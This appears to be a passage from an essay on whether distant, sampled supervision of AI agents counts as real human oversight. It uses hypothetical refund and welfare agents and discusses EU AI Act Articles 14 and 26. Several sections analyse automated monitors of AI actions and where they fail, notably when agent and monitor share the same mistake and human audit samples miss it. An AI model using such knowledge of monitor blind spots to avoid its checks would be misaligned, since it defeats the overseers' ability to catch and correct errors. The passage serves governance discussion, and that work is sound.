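In the debate over autonomous weapons, Peter Asaro argued that a person must make a decision shortly before each attack. Mark Roorda replied that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to understand, for example, whether the enemy could tamper with the weapon and whether staff could deactivate it immediately.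 A shop can have the same problem if the person supervising its refund agent inherits the settings from a colleague who has left, and nobody else knows why the approval threshold is $200.

### The case that distant oversight is nominal

A sceptic could argue that nobody really oversees an agent at this distance:

1. A person is responsible for what happens only if they know enough about it and can change it.
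2. A supervisor of thousands of runs knows almost nothing about any single action when the agent takes it.
3. The supervisor is therefore not responsible for most of the agent's actions.
4. Oversight is nominal if the overseer isn't responsible for what they oversee.
5. Supervision of thousands of runs is therefore mostly nominal.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Under the sampling plan for the refund agent, a person checks 500 large refunds and reads 300 other traces, so no person looks at the remaining 9,200 requests.

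One reply is that managers answer for work they never see. The head of a restaurant kitchen doesn't taste every dish, but is responsible if careless storage rules make customers ill. To be responsible, the head needs to know how the kitchen stores food and be able to change the rules. Likewise, a refund supervisor can know roughly how often the agent fails and can lower its spending limit. If this reply is right, step 3 doesn't follow, because a person can be responsible for an action they never saw if they knew how the agent generally behaves and could have changed that behavior.

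The reply works only for supervisors who resemble managers. The sceptic is right about supervisors who can't change the agent's instructions, limits or workload, because they don't set the policy. The sceptic is also right about those who have never measured the agent's error rate, because they know neither its individual actions nor its general pattern of behaviour. And unlike a cook who ignores the storage rules, an agent can't share the blame, so all of it falls on the people who built, deployed and supervised it.

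Even a good manager can't hear each claimant's case. If the welfare agent gets 1% of claims wrong, someone can be held accountable for that rate, but 100 people a month still receive a wrong decision that no person has reviewed. Few customers would mind this for a small refund, but when a benefit pays the rent, it is reasonable to expect a person to look at the case, at least if the claimant asks.

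### Blaming someone who had no power

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

The Tempe crash partly fits this description. Investigators blamed both the operator and Uber, but prosecutors charged only the operator, with negligent homicide.

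An employer can create a moral crumple zone with a job description. Suppose the welfare agent proposes 2,000 refusals a month, and the office has one officer sign them all at three minutes each. The officer's contract makes them responsible for every decision, although nobody could study a claim properly in three minutes. Most of the responsibility for a wrong refusal belongs to the managers who designed the job.

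The officer may be partly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they should, and that designers must make this check possible. An officer who realised in the first week that three minutes was too short and told nobody shares some responsibility.

People seem to notice when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings may not match a person's actual responsibility, but an officer who feels unconnected to the outcome may make less effort to check it.

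In a 2022 critique of human-oversight policies, Ben Green warned of a related danger, that a promise of human review can make a faulty system look acceptable. Sterz and colleagues report that Green analysed 41 policy documents and concluded that the evidence doesn't show people can do the oversight such policies expect. He wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on their oversight. The welfare office could test this by planting wrongful refusals among old claims and counting how many its officers catch.

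Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and warn against dismissing human oversight altogether, since people have caught automated systems' errors in some studies. Their view is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. By checking whether officers catch most of the planted refusals, the office can learn, before any claimant suffers, whether it has good reason to rely on them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

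The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

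- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this list covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but includes little about intentions. They also point out that it includes the system's output but not its input. A welfare officer who sees only a clear explanation of a refusal, without the claimant's documents, may be unable to tell that the agent misread a date.

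Article 14 mainly binds providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). Gardhouse and colleagues think this leaves a gap, because the Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise, but doesn't clearly oblige them to carry out the oversight measures the provider designed. An organisation can also be both, since building an agent for a high-risk purpose can make it a provider, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

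Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. It probably would not cover the refund agent, because ordinary shop refunds are not among the listed high-risk uses. The welfare agent would be covered, since the European Commission gives a system that decides on unemployment benefits as an example of a high-risk use. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not remove high-risk status, so adding a human signature would not exempt the welfare agent. The draft guidelines also treat agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system.

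As of December 2026, these obligations are law but do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as welfare decisions. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in certain regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### Whether sampled review could comply

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human review of every decision only for remote biometric identification. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The Article has no such rule for welfare claims, which suggests that it was not meant to require a person to check every output of every high-risk system.

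Sampling alone would probably still not be enough. The overseer must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and someone who reads only a sample of finished cases cannot override the rest. The welfare office would have a stronger argument if it also waited before putting refusals into effect, alerted officers to unusual patterns, gave them a working stop button and had a person reconsider any claim on request.

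No one can yet be certain whether supervision at a distance counts as human oversight. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to define "effective" oversight. Technical standards may help, and Gardhouse and colleagues expected those for high-risk systems by the end of 2026. But they note that the standard on accuracy offers metrics and methods without setting a pass mark. A standard on oversight might likewise not specify how many cases an officer has to read.

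Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, including for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. If the agent refuses a claim that never enters the sample, no person has taken part in the decision, so the office would need to rely on an exception.

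Gardhouse and colleagues' deeper objection to Article 14 is that it assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. Someone must specify the trigger for an emergency stop in advance, and undoing an action requires a safe state to return to. This is a serious problem for agents that act quickly and irreversibly, but less so for the welfare agent, because the office can hold a refusal for several days before sending it.

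Governments have begun to publish guidance specifically about agents. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's powers in advance and choosing significant checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions. This approach accepts that an agent will do much of its work without approval, but the organisation still has to decide which actions require approval.

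### A person decides every consequential action

One position is that a person should make every decision that seriously affects somebody. Its great advantage is that someone considers each case before harm occurs, and everyone knows who decided. Asaro's view of weapons is based on a similar idea.

The main difficulty is the number of decisions. If the office treats every claim as consequential, officers will have 10,000 decisions a month to review and will soon be approving them without proper checks. The office would do better to concentrate on refusals and reduced payments, which do the most immediate harm to claimants. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 such decisions take 500 hours a month, or full-time work for about three people, which is expensive but which a welfare office could reasonably pay for.

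Claims that the agent grants by mistake would still get through, and these can also hurt claimants if the office later demands the money back. The office would need to check a sample of granted claims.

A person can decide the largest refund cases, but many small frauds would still get through because none of them is consequential on its own.

### People set rules and audit, while automated monitors check actions

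Automated monitors can check every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, its monitor caught 89% of dangerous commands, far more than people did. People can then concentrate on what they can know from a distance, such as error rates, limits and unusual patterns. If they understand the monitor and can change its rules, they can answer for the results as a manager would.

The arrangement is weakest when the agent and the monitor make the same mistake, which is more likely if both use the same model or the same faulty instructions. Suppose the welfare agent wrongly refuses 100 claims a month, half of them because it misreads the rules in the same way the monitor does. If the monitor catches none of that half and 89% of the rest, it stops about 45 wrongful refusals and misses about 55.

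Human auditors could discover the shared mistake, but their chances depend on which cases they sample. A random sample of 300 from all 10,000 claims would contain fewer than two of the 55 missed refusals on average, and would have a 19% chance of containing none. If the auditors sampled 300 cases only from the roughly 1,955 refusals that the monitor let through, they would see about eight on average. They would also have to recognise the mistake, which becomes harder if years of relying on monitors have weakened their knowledge of the rules.

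A monitor also can't take responsibility. If it wrongly approves a refusal, the claimant needs a person who can explain the decision and change it. Treating the monitor as the overseer recreates the sceptic's problem, because nobody then understands the decision or answers for it.

For the refund agent, this is probably the best of the four positions, as long as the payment system enforces spending limits and people check the large refunds. In the welfare office, monitors could check the claims that the agent grants and look for mistakes by both officers and the agent, but they should not make the final decision on refusals.

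### Agents that people cannot oversee should not be deployed

Green's demand for evidence leads naturally to the stricter position that an organisation shouldn't use an agent unless it can show that people are able to detect and correct the agent's serious mistakes. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that benefits instead of on the people who might suffer. The position is most persuasive for the welfare agent, because claimants can't switch to another welfare office.

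The strongest objection is that not using an agent can also hurt people. If the office's staff wrongly refuse 300 claims a month and the agent would wrongly refuse 100, keeping the agent out would mean 200 more wrongful refusals every month. The staff may also receive little effective oversight.

However, the office can make this comparison only if it has tested the agent on claims whose correct outcomes it knows. It also has to know that the agent's mistakes can be corrected, since 100 irreversible refusals could do more harm than 300 that can be overturned on appeal. The position is therefore more convincing as an argument for testing agents before launch than for banning agents that act alone. A refund agent with a low spending limit could pass such a test fairly easily.

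### Better-aligned models will reduce the need for oversight

A better-aligned model more reliably does what people intend and recognises when it shouldn't proceed. If agents make fewer mistakes, checking them becomes less worthwhile, and at some point interrupting a supervisor does more harm than the mistakes it prevents would.

But someone has to establish that mistakes are that rare in the agent's particular job, so an organization would need to keep sampling the agent's work and enforcing limits while it reduced the number of approvals.

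It also matters whose intentions the agent follows. A welfare office under pressure to cut spending may want a strict reading of every rule, while a claimant wants the benefit of the doubt. An agent could follow the office's instructions perfectly and still treat people unjustly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly consider human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

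Better models can therefore replace much of the human work of catching errors, but people still have to choose the policy and hear complaints about it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. The deployer has to provide it, however accurate the agent is.
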